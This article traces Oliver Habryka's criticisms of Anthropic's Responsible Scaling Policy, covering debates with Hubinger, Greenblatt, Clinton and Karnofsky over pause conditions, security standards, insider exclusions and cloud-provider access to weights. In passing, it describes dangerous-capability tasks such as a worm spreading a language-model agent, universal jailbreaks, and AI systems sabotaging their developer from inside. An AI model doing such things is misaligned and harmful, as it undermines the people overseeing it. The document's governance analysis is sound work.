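# Oliver Habryka's criticism of changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

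## What Anthropic promised in 2023, and Habryka's first objection

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to have certain safeguards in place before training or releasing models above a given level of danger. No law required Anthropic to write the policy and no outside body enforced it, so much of the argument since then has been about how far a company is obliged to keep its voluntary commitments.

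Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that operates LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety researchers, including Anthropic's, argue in public. His first objection to the RSP, in October 2023, was that he did not see how its security requirements could ever force Anthropic to stop.

### How version 1.0 worked

Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes, meaning events that an AI model directly causes, that would not have happened without it, and that are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Strictly speaking, "ASL-3" named a set of safeguards, but Anthropic also used the label for any model dangerous enough to need them.

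| Level | Which models | Required to train and store the model | Required to deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of much use (Claude 2, at the time) | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, misuse reporting |
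| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat, and that states can beat only at significant expense; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Experts try to extract catastrophic help and fail; automated misuse detection |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined until Anthropic was about to train ASL-3 models | Undefined | Undefined |

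Anthropic called the storage requirements in the table "containment measures", and they governed whether it could continue training. They mostly addressed theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The deployment measures governed only whether people could use the finished model, inside or outside the company.

A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous abilities, or if someone could bring them out with further work costing less than 1% as much as the original training. Training a model to refuse did not keep it below ASL-3, because a thief could undo that training within the same cost limit. For misuse, Anthropic was still developing its tests, starting with biological weapons. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks, which it described as placeholders. Each was meant to take a human expert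 two to eight hours. One was to build a counterfeit of Anthropic's API that steals customers' access keys, and another was to write a worm that spreads a language-model agent across badly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

The company promised to run such tests every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have taken to train if training techniques had not improved. Anthropic wanted the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger to begin. A model just below the trigger at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, so the company should detect that it had passed the trigger slightly before it reached the danger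 point.

If the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If not, it would pause and study the model. If the study confirmed that the model was close to the next level, Anthropic could not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the study showed that the test was too cautious, Anthropic could write a new test, amend the policy to match and resume training. If a model had already passed into the next level, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

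Anthropic stated the general principle in bold type on the second page. Following the ASL scheme committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, because a catastrophic risk from competitors' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

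Anthropic drew attention to the clause in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, where it called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable thing in the RSP. Outside readers understood the clause the same way. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post about the policy's 2026 replacement on the research blog of the governance institute GovAI, Williams and Freund described the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the required safeguards were not ready.

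Anthropic could, however, change the policy with the approval of its board of directors, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up as part of its own governance. It had to publish changes before acting on them, and it expected most of them to be small. The policy made one large exception. If a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help stop it, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments and with as much public explanation as possible. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) called the commitments its "current best guess" and said it would almost certainly need to correct course.

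The only strict requirements for an ordinary amendment are a board vote, a consultation and a notice, and Anthropic set no limit on what such an amendment could remove. This is odd, because the emergency clause suggests that a substantial loosening would require something close to a world crisis.

### The exchange with Evan Hubinger

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft the RSP, posted *RSPs are pauses done right* as evhub (2023) on 14 October 2023. In it, he made the case for such policies to people who wanted AI development halted. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have in mind some condition for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into companies' policies and then into law. He thought companies would agree to this more readily than to an immediate halt, because the strictest conditions would constrain only future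 models, and people give up potential future value more easily than value they already have.

That is a good argument for why companies would sign, but it is also a reason to wonder how much they were giving up, as some of Hubinger's readers said. The commenter aaguirre, defending the Future of Life Institute's open letter from that spring calling for a pause, replied that a company pausing "until" it judged things safe would face the same competitive pressure that was already driving the race. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling an interviewer that the plan slows the company down only where absolutely necessary.

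Habryka's own argument with Hubinger began two weeks later, in the comments on *We're Not Ready*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he would pause AI development immediately if it were up to him, but since it wasn't, scaling policies looked like a good compromise. A commenter, Akash, complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what would let it resume.

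Hubinger replied that it seemed clear Akash had not read the document. He pointed to the bold sentence on the second page and quoted at length the ASL-3 security requirement, the expert testing requirement and the definition of ASL-3. He said these safeguards were not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, but that the conditions were explicit, and he called the complaint one of several "exceedingly lazy takes".

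Habryka agreed with Akash. He said the deployment measures were real but had no bearing on when Anthropic would stop building bigger models, and he did not think much of the danger came from deployment. The remaining measures, on security, had nothing to do with how the models behaved, he said, and Anthropic could carry them out whenever it liked, regardless of how the facts turned out. He added that Anthropic had not yet specified in the policy the conditions under which it would go on to ASL-4.

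Hubinger conceded only that the RSP did not yet set out any conditions *other than security* for stopping the training of new models. But he said the security conditions could trigger a pause on their own, and Anthropic had promised to develop further conditions by the time it reached ASL-3.

Habryka replied that he did not understand how they could. The appendix to the policy was a checklist. Working through it would cost money, but he could not imagine Anthropic wanting to continue scaling and being unable to, which is what he took "pause" to mean. He compared it to OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial fraction of its computing power on alignment research, which he said had a real cost but which nobody would describe as a commitment to conditionally pause.

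Hubinger's best reply was that Anthropic had to finish the security work *before* it had an ASL-3 model, and had to wait if the model came first. He agreed that humanity knows in principle how to do this kind of work, so Anthropic could always unblock itself with enough time and effort. He granted that this was "a relatively weak commitment" to pausing, but thought this defensible because a model that only just reached ASL-3 would not be very dangerous if it stayed inside the company. How Anthropic would define ASL-4 therefore mattered a lot. Habryka answered that calling this a commitment to pause was barely true literally and misleading in what it implied, and proposed that they end the discussion there.

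Hubinger's and Habryka's positions are closer than the tone suggests. A security pause would last from the day a model trips the ASL-3 tests until the day Anthropic finishes the security work, so there is no pause if the work finishes first. Hubinger was right that the policy allowed for a pause. Habryka was saying that Anthropic had enough control over when the work finished to make sure there never was one. Defenders of the policy could accept that too. In its announcement, Anthropic presented the arrangement as an incentive, with further scaling as the reward for solving the safety problems. On that view, avoiding a pause by finishing the security work early is a success.

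Whether "checklist" was a fair word is harder to settle. Much of the appendix reads like one, with items such as keeping an inventory of every software component, signing software builds cryptographically, sweeping the premises for intruders, and giving staff access to the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloads. But in the main text, Anthropic promised measures "designed to harden our security" so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to succeed, and a company could complete every item on a list without achieving that result. The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether Anthropic was promising the result or only the attempt. The company also said it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. In 2023 Habryka assumed that Anthropic could meet them, but two years later he argued that it had not.

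His description fits the higher levels much less well. Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4 described security that would make theft prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself. Anthropic expected this to take new research and years of planning, so a company could not simply buy it off a list. But in October 2023 the sketch did not commit Anthropic to anything, so it could not support Hubinger's claim about the policy as it stood.

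Akash's complaint, taken literally, was too strong. Version 1.0 did contain a trigger for a pause and a condition for ending it, at least for the step to ASL-3. But Anthropic could also avoid a pause by amending the policy, which neither Hubinger nor Habryka discussed in this exchange. That omission became important in 2026, when Hubinger defended his comments as statements about what the text said at the time.

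### The prediction market

Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security commitments would lead to a pause, and suggested a prediction market on the question. Habryka opened one on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. Bettors could trade on whether the RSP's security commitments, as they stood on 28 October 2023, would lead Anthropic to stop scaling for a month or more.

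The market resolves to whatever Habryka and Hubinger jointly conclude. If they disagree, Habryka is to ask Buck Shlegeris, Nate Soares, Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, in that order, moving to the next person if one does not answer within a day or so or does not want to look into it. Karnofsky and Christiano had some stake in the idea, since Karnofsky advocated scaling policies and Christiano was an originator of the framework that Anthropic had followed. At Hubinger's request, Habryka postponed any negative resolution until Anthropic reached ASL-4, because a security pause could come at any point during ASL-3. He also allowed the market to resolve earlier if both men came to think the answer would not change, for example because RSPs no longer existed.

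Someone asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the 2023 commitments with others. Habryka, who was betting on No, said he would resolve to Yes if the new commitments were roughly "strictly stronger" than the old ones, and to No if they had changed in a mixture of ways, since the old commitments would then not really have mattered. Read literally, his first condition would produce a Yes even without a pause. Presumably he meant that a pause under stricter rules would still count.

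Even with that fixed, the question is an imprecise test of the disagreement. The answer could be No because Anthropic finished its security work in time, as the policy's defenders hoped, or because it relaxed the requirements. It could also be Yes after a pause that achieved little. One commenter thought it fairly likely that Anthropic would stop for a month or two, make a token improvement and resume, and gave only about a 5% chance to a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems. A pause might also never become public, and Hubinger said he did not know whether Anthropic would announce an internal one.

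The market's odds moved towards Habryka's view. The probability of a pause was 35% early on, which led one commenter who shared his doubts to write that the commitment might be more concrete than it had seemed. Copies of the market page show 21% in February 2025 and 11% in October 2025, with trading due to close on 1 January. The fall is weak evidence of anything except that traders had seen no pause, because the market was small and such prices tend to fall as time passes without the event.

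It was still open in October 2025, and there is no known record of whether or how Habryka and Hubinger resolved it. Habryka's rule about replaced commitments suggests the answer is No, because Anthropic later rewrote the security requirements and, in May 2025, excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 standard (Anthropic 2026, list of policy versions).

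## The rewritten policy of October 2024 and the changes before ASL-3 took effect

After about thirteen months, Anthropic replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024. The company kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but rewrote most of the rules for deciding whether its safeguards were adequate.

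Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also reported how well the company had followed the old rules. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, had been unclear about where to record changes to its placeholder tests, and had left out some standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that the policy needed more flexibility.

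### The new security standard

In version 1.0, Anthropic listed security measures and said they should stop non-state attackers. In version 2.0, it promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and specified which attackers it meant. The table compares the two texts and adds version 2.2, of May 2025, in which Anthropic changed only the treatment of employees.

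| Attacker | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies | Unlikely to succeed | In scope | In scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| States using broad, untargeted attacks | Can succeed only at significant expense | In scope | In scope |
| States targeting Anthropic specifically | Can succeed only at significant expense | Out of scope | Out of scope |
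| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Insider-threat program, no stated level of protection | In scope | In scope |
| Employees with such access | Insider-threat program, no stated level of protection | In scope, unless highly sophisticated and working for a state | Out of scope |

The clearest loss is in the fourth row. In 2023 Anthropic promised to make theft expensive even for a determined state, and in 2024 it no longer promised anything about such states. But it named employees more plainly than before as attackers it had to defend against.

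To claim that it met the standard, Anthropic had to map the threats to the weights, follow industry security frameworks and extend them where necessary, plan audits that included independent testing by expert attackers, and document how the safeguards would work on partners' systems. It expected this work to require 5–10% of its employees. Staff would then write up the case in a "Safeguards Report". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether the case was good enough and share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

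Anthropic kept much of the 2023 checklist as a plan rather than a requirement. Its page of policy updates gave what it called "non-binding descriptions" of its future ASL-3 safeguards, including the software inventory, the sweeps for intruders and the decoy files meant to expose attackers. Habryka had complained in 2023 that a checklist could never force a pause. Anthropic had now made the result binding and the list optional. In principle this is more demanding, but the company's own executives judge whether the result has been achieved.

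The new policy also added ways to avoid a pause. If the full safeguards were not ready, the two officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to put in place, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. Anthropic expected that, with these options, harsher steps "should rarely be necessary". It still promised to pause training of any model at least as capable as one that did not yet meet the security standard. A footnote confirmed that meeting this standard was enough to continue training, even if the deployment safeguards were not ready, which is how Habryka had read the first version.

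### New triggers, a longer interval and the competitor footnote

Anthropic also changed what would trigger ASL-3. The new policy defined two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A model would reach the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It would reach the second, on AI research, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or speed up the field so much that effective compute grew about a thousandfold in a year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a thousandfold increase is roughly two years of progress (35 × 35) in one.

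The old autonomy test, built on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, no longer triggered ASL-3. It became a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test further and aim to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready. Anthropic said it no longer believed abilities at this level required the full ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic still required a full round of testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute, but it lengthened the time-based trigger from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, because it did not think the science of evaluation could yet support a precise figure. In place of the buffer, it required only informal forecasts of how much a model's results would improve before the next round of tests.

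A new footnote is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal in 2023 to treat competitors' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. In it, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. Anthropic did keep to its 2023 position in how it measured CBRN risk, comparing its models with what people could find online in 2023.

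Anthropic's 2023 text had allowed a substantial loosening only in an emergency on the scale of an imminent global catastrophe. A careless competitor is a far more ordinary event, and people who worried about an AI race expected one. Anthropic did not mention the footnote in the list of notable changes at the end of the document.

### Habryka's question and the answers

Habryka commented on LessWrong the same day that he was most interested in the ASL-3 security commitments. He had thought Anthropic was unlikely to stick with the original ones, and he was curious whether they had changed. A year earlier he had treated those commitments as a list that the company could work through whenever it liked. Now he expected the company to abandon them, though he did not yet accuse it of anything.

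Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, answered by quoting the old and new standards. He called the new one "more vague and meta" and said Anthropic had indeed abandoned various specifics. He thought it was closer to a set of security themes than to an if-then commitment, which requires certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability. He also thought it was very far from passing the "LeCun test", which a policy passes if it would still restrain a company when the person in charge thought the dangers were nonsense, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun largely does. He pointed out that Anthropic had promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once the research organization RAND published a report on protecting model weights. RAND had published the report in May 2024, but the list had not appeared.

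Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed that the policy had lost specifics. But he thought the new standard was much more specific about the most important things, namely whom Anthropic had to defend against and how it had to model the threats and check its defenses. He still thought the auditing guidance was too imprecise to pass the LeCun test.

This persuaded Stein-Perlman, who added a note saying he had changed his mind. He wrote that nobody yet knew which measures would be best, so a company that bound itself to particular measures would waste resources. He now preferred higher-level commitments, although strong versions of those would need outside auditors.

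Version 2.0 fell well short of that. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether its models were safe. When Stein-Perlman asked for more, an Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no organization able to do such an audit. A member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, answered that the group's capacity was limited, but that companies' limited willingness to share access and information was the bigger constraint.

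Some of the criticism that autumn was mistaken. A staff member of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, complained that Anthropic had abandoned precisely defined thresholds. Stein-Perlman replied that the old policy had never really had them, since its autonomy tasks were only illustrations. He had also accused Anthropic of misdescribing the old autonomy threshold, but he withdrew the charge after Hubinger and another commenter went through the text with him.

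So the answer to Habryka's question was yes, the security commitments had changed, though only some parts had become weaker. Little else that he wrote about these revisions before the autumn of 2025 is on record. Other people made the two accusations that followed in May.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the first model it put under ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the step precautionary and said Anthropic had not determined that the model needed the safeguards. However, Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that ASL-3 was necessary. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as past a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise, so the precaution was mandatory.

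On the same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in Obsolete. He charged that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had launched a model under ASL-3 without doing so. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, repeated the charge on LessWrong, citing the article.

Anthropic dropped the promise in two stages. In version 1.0, it had promised to define the abilities that make a model ASL-4, and to write tests for early signs of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It made the same promise for every later level. In version 2.0, Anthropic removed this general rule and said only that it was working on the ASL-4 thresholds and would check any model past the ASL-3 thresholds against them before deploying it. This moved the deadline from training to deployment, and Anthropic no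 longer promised to write the tests in advance. It did not mention these changes in the change log for version 2.0.

In the change log for version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released on 31 March 2025, Anthropic admitted that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models (N+1 is the next level up). It said that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. An archived copy from 2 April already contains this passage, so Anthropic did not add it in response to the critics.

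Few people would have come across the passage, though, because it is on the last page of a PDF. In its website summary, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. The site links to a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for version 2.2 but not for 2.0 or 2.1. Lovely later amended his article to say that the redline did discuss the change. "Quietly" is a fair description of October 2024, when Anthropic removed the promise without comment, but less so of March 2025, when it disclosed the change and gave a reason, though not prominently.

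A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had changed how ASLs worked in October 2024. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if the company can reverse it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not simply update the policy at any time, because changes had to go through the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust. The procedure did require this, but as in 2023, it did not limit what changes they could approve.

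Hubinger was blunter in his reply to Samin, writing, "This is false." He said that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, which he named as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both and published the details. CBRN-4 meant substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons program, and AI R&D-4 meant automating an entry-level researcher's work. Lovely answered that he meant only that Anthropic had changed the 2023 promise, not that it had dropped ASL-4 altogether. He pointed out that Anthropic had still not said what the ASL-4 safeguards for CBRN-4 would involve. He and others also noticed that Hubinger had one threshold wrong. AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the model was not pursuing its own goals. The threshold that required ASL-4 security was AI R&D-5, the thousandfold acceleration.

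Hubinger was right on the narrower point, since the ASL-4 thresholds were public seven weeks before the release. Lovely was right that the policy did not contain the warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised in 2023, although Anthropic had by then run tests of this kind. Most of what the promise was meant to secure existed when Opus 4 came out, but Anthropic was no longer obliged to have it ready before training, for this level or any later one. One commenter thought this made it hard to keep using the word "commitment" for things that Anthropic changes when it sees fit.

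### Sophisticated insiders

Greenblatt raised the second complaint the day after the release. On 14 May, eight days before it announced ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had issued version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which narrowed the security standard it was about to apply.

Anthropic changed one footnote. It had previously promised robust controls against most insider risk and put only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" out of scope. In the new footnote, which it reprinted in its ASL-3 report, it excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The definition of "sophisticated" is based on access rather than skill, and covers anyone inside the company who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access. Only employees who could not get access to such systems remained in scope. Anthropic did not explain which systems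 it meant. Whether the staff of the cloud companies that host its models count as insiders became an issue only in November.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It argued that the danger at the CBRN threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. At AI R&D-4, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

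Greenblatt doubted that the change was minor. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get this kind of access, and he guessed it might be a large share of the technical staff. If so, he was skeptical that Anthropic could be highly protected even against organized criminals, whom the standard still covered, because a typical attack is to hack an insider and use that person's access. He added that employees would find it harder to judge the company's security, because their easiest check is to consider how they would steal the weights themselves, and Anthropic no longer claimed to prevent that.

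He had some sympathy for the argument about weapons but rejected the one about AI research, because ASL-3 security had to suffice for every model up to the next threshold. Models near that threshold might be speeding up AI research several times over, and a state or a less careful company would badly want to steal them. This is the stronger of his objections, since Anthropic had defended the footnote by describing the risk at the point where ASL-3 begins.

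Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had already broken its policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it. He asked why Anthropic would lower the standard if its defenses had met the old one at that point. He also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up, or a late assessment might have exposed a weakness that Anthropic then covered until the policy changed. It might also have decided about the model only after 14 May, though he hoped it had not. He complained that outsiders could not tell which of these possibilities was true.

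In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls, but it measured them against the new footnote and did not say whether they would have satisfied the old one. Some of the controls do restrain the insiders it had just excluded. For example, anyone who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and access is granted for a limited time. Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. A year earlier, it had put the share at around 8% and expected it to grow.

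Greenblatt did not think the immediate stakes were high, and he considered most other companies' safety policies worse. He also credited Anthropic for publishing and explaining its changes. Those explanations covered why the company considered the lower standard adequate, but not why it had lowered the standard eight days before the release.

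## The November 2025 charge that Anthropic was breaking its security commitment

In May 2025, Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had lowered its security standard because it was not meeting the old one. On 18 November, Habryka argued in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that it was probably not meeting the lowered standard either. The post is about the cloud companies that run Claude for Anthropic's customers. Claude's weights have to be on those companies' machines, so Anthropic's security can be no better than theirs.

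Habryka had sent a version of the argument to an Anthropic employee a month or two earlier, and Stein-Perlman had raised the subject publicly before that. On the day Habryka posted, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage voiced concern about this, which prompted Habryka to tidy up his message and publish it.

### The argument

Habryka's case has four premises and a conclusion:

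1. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promises to be highly protected against a list of attackers that includes "corporate espionage teams". Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have such teams too.
2. Neither of the policy's exclusions covers these companies. "Insiders" means people who work at Anthropic. The other exclusion is for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and Habryka thought it highly unlikely that Anthropic meant the cloud companies by that.
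3. Claude's weights are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers.
4. A senior executive at one of these companies could arrange access to the machines for an espionage team, and a competent team could then obtain the weights.
5. So Anthropic is probably not keeping its promise.

Habryka did not allege that anyone had tried this. He wrote that he didn't think Anthropic's choice was "that reckless", and that he didn't know whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. When a reader asked how good security could be bad, one answer was that companies might race less if rivals could steal the result of a hundred-billion-dollar training run. Another was that governments could use stolen weights to check whether a secretly developed model threatened them.

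In the comments he said he didn't particularly care about these security commitments, but did care about "the RSP meaning anything at all". He had long believed the policy was a poor guide to Anthropic's priorities. He wanted this to become common knowledge so that people would work on kinds of governance that do not rely on companies holding themselves to their own policies.

Habryka added in a postscript that he understood Microsoft's data centers to be substantially less secure than Google's or Amazon's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's abilities could now get at the weights. This would be a much worse breach, because it would not need an executive's help. But he offered no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation, and said he was "really not confident" of it.

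### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, opened a LessWrong account to respond. He thanked Habryka for holding the company accountable and said that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud platforms. He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, and that he would agree it was in violation if it had. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

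Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. If so, he agreed that Anthropic was in compliance, at least on everything outside the postscript, but he remained skeptical because he had only Clinton's word for it. He also emailed the question. According to Habryka, Clinton replied very briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concerns in the post, and also made some comments off the record.

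These two answers are compatible, since Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere and that standard can include an exclusion. But a reader of the public comment could easily conclude that Anthropic was protected against the attack Habryka described, while Clinton apparently meant in the email that Anthropic had never promised that protection.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic since 2023, wrote more directly that the threat was out of scope, and he thought the May update made this clear. He also doubted that these companies had teams assigned to steal from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable.

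Habryka replied with his own guesses. He thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of this kind of work, and roughly a 6% chance that any of them would, within the next year, consider it worth the risk to try to take a competitor's weights this way. If an attempt came out, he expected a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which would be a very big deal but not unprecedented. Max Hodak, arguing with him on Twitter, put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero, because executives would go to prison. Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit felonies under pressure.

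The 6% has little bearing on whether Anthropic was in breach, because its policy listed kinds of attacker and did not limit the promise to those likely to attack. As Habryka pointed out to Hodak, it would be odd to promise protection against corporate espionage but leave out the companies with the most reason to want the weights. The 50% is a bigger problem for his argument, since it means there was an even chance that none of the three had a team able to do what he described. His "probably" is therefore justified only if Anthropic had to be protected against that kind of attacker whether or not one currently existed. This is a natural way to read a security standard, but Habryka didn't say so explicitly.

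### Who counts as an insider

Most of the remaining argument was about the word "insiders." Habryka said everyone he had asked took it to mean people who worked at Anthropic, or at most its contractors as well. He argued that if the word included people at any company that held the weights, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of its rivals, accept their promise not to use them, and still comply.

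Karnofsky looked up "insider risk" and found a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, that he thought supported something closer to his own reading. He considered people with authorized access a natural category, wherever they worked, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company already has selfish reasons to limit their number and vet them. He acknowledged that his reading might be the unusual one. He said it was influenced by his view that the main danger from models at this level came from individual terrorists or small groups, and that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough to address that danger.

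Habryka tried to show how much the definition mattered by estimating how many people the exclusion covered under each reading. He and the people he had consulted thought it covered roughly 50–100 people. By his estimate, Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000–3,000, because it included everyone at the cloud companies who could get to the machines. He thought a difference that large should not depend on an ambiguous word.

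Karnofsky objected to the larger figure. He thought the definition covered more people inside Anthropic than outside it, and he did not believe that thousands of people at its partners had *authorized* access to the weights. Habryka replied that authorization was irrelevant, since a thief acts without permission. Anthropic's May footnote had defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", and far more people have access to a machine than have permission to handle the weights on it.

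Karnofsky then conceded that he had been associating sophisticated insiders with authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way. By this point the discussion involved three definitions, with different consequences for the charge.

| Who is excluded | Estimated number | Must Anthropic protect against cloud executives? |
|---|---|---|
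| People at Anthropic with access to systems that process the weights (Habryka's reading) | 50–100 | Yes |
| People at Anthropic or its partners with access to those systems (what Habryka first took Karnofsky to mean) | 2,000–3,000 | No |
| People at Anthropic or its partners with authorized access to the weights (what Karnofsky said he meant) | No figure given; most of them at Anthropic | Yes, unless they have authorized access |

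All of these numbers are guesses by people who had no way to count. Habryka's lower figure may well be too low even on his own reading, since Greenblatt had guessed in May that a large share of Anthropic's technical staff could get the relevant access, which would probably come to more than 100 people. But Habryka's point does not need precise figures. The charge fails immediately on the broadest definition, and on either of the others it depends on how good the defenses are.

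This is why Habryka thought Karnofsky's clarification made his post "very relevant again". If the exclusion covered only people with authorized access, it did not cover the many data center managers and executives who lacked it but could, he believed, get hold of the weights. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from those people, and he did not think it could.

He was also surprised that anyone at Google, Amazon or Microsoft had authorized access. He wondered whether Karnofsky meant that top executives, such as Microsoft's Satya Nadella or Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, counted as authorized simply because Anthropic could not otherwise use their companies' machines. He found this very confusing because it seemed to let rivals study the weights.

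Karnofsky said that several of Habryka's statements misread him, but he answered only two points. He said that Anthropic would still treat a theft as a security incident even if the thief was outside the standard's scope. He also explained why he thought Anthropic was in compliance. His "current impression" was that the company was highly protected against everyone in scope, including partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. He had said earlier that people can have access to information and still be unable to take it elsewhere, and that he guessed theft would be quite difficult for those without authorization. He added that compliance wasn't his call and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

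Karnofsky ended up closer to Habryka's view of what Anthropic had promised. He had first called the threat out of scope, but now placed many of the people Habryka was worried about in scope. Their main remaining disagreement was whether the defenses worked. Habryka thought they probably did not, but did not know how to make progress on the question. He believed hundreds of people still had both opportunity and motive, or perhaps only tens, depending on who had authorized access. Karnofsky had nothing more to add.

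### Which premises outsiders could check

Most of the public textual evidence on the meaning of "insider" favors Habryka. When Anthropic reprinted the standard in its ASL-3 report, it attached the footnote containing the exclusion to the words "internal employees". In the May 2025 change log entry, which is still in version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic justified the exclusion by referring to the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. Neither passage suggests that Anthropic was thinking of people at other companies.

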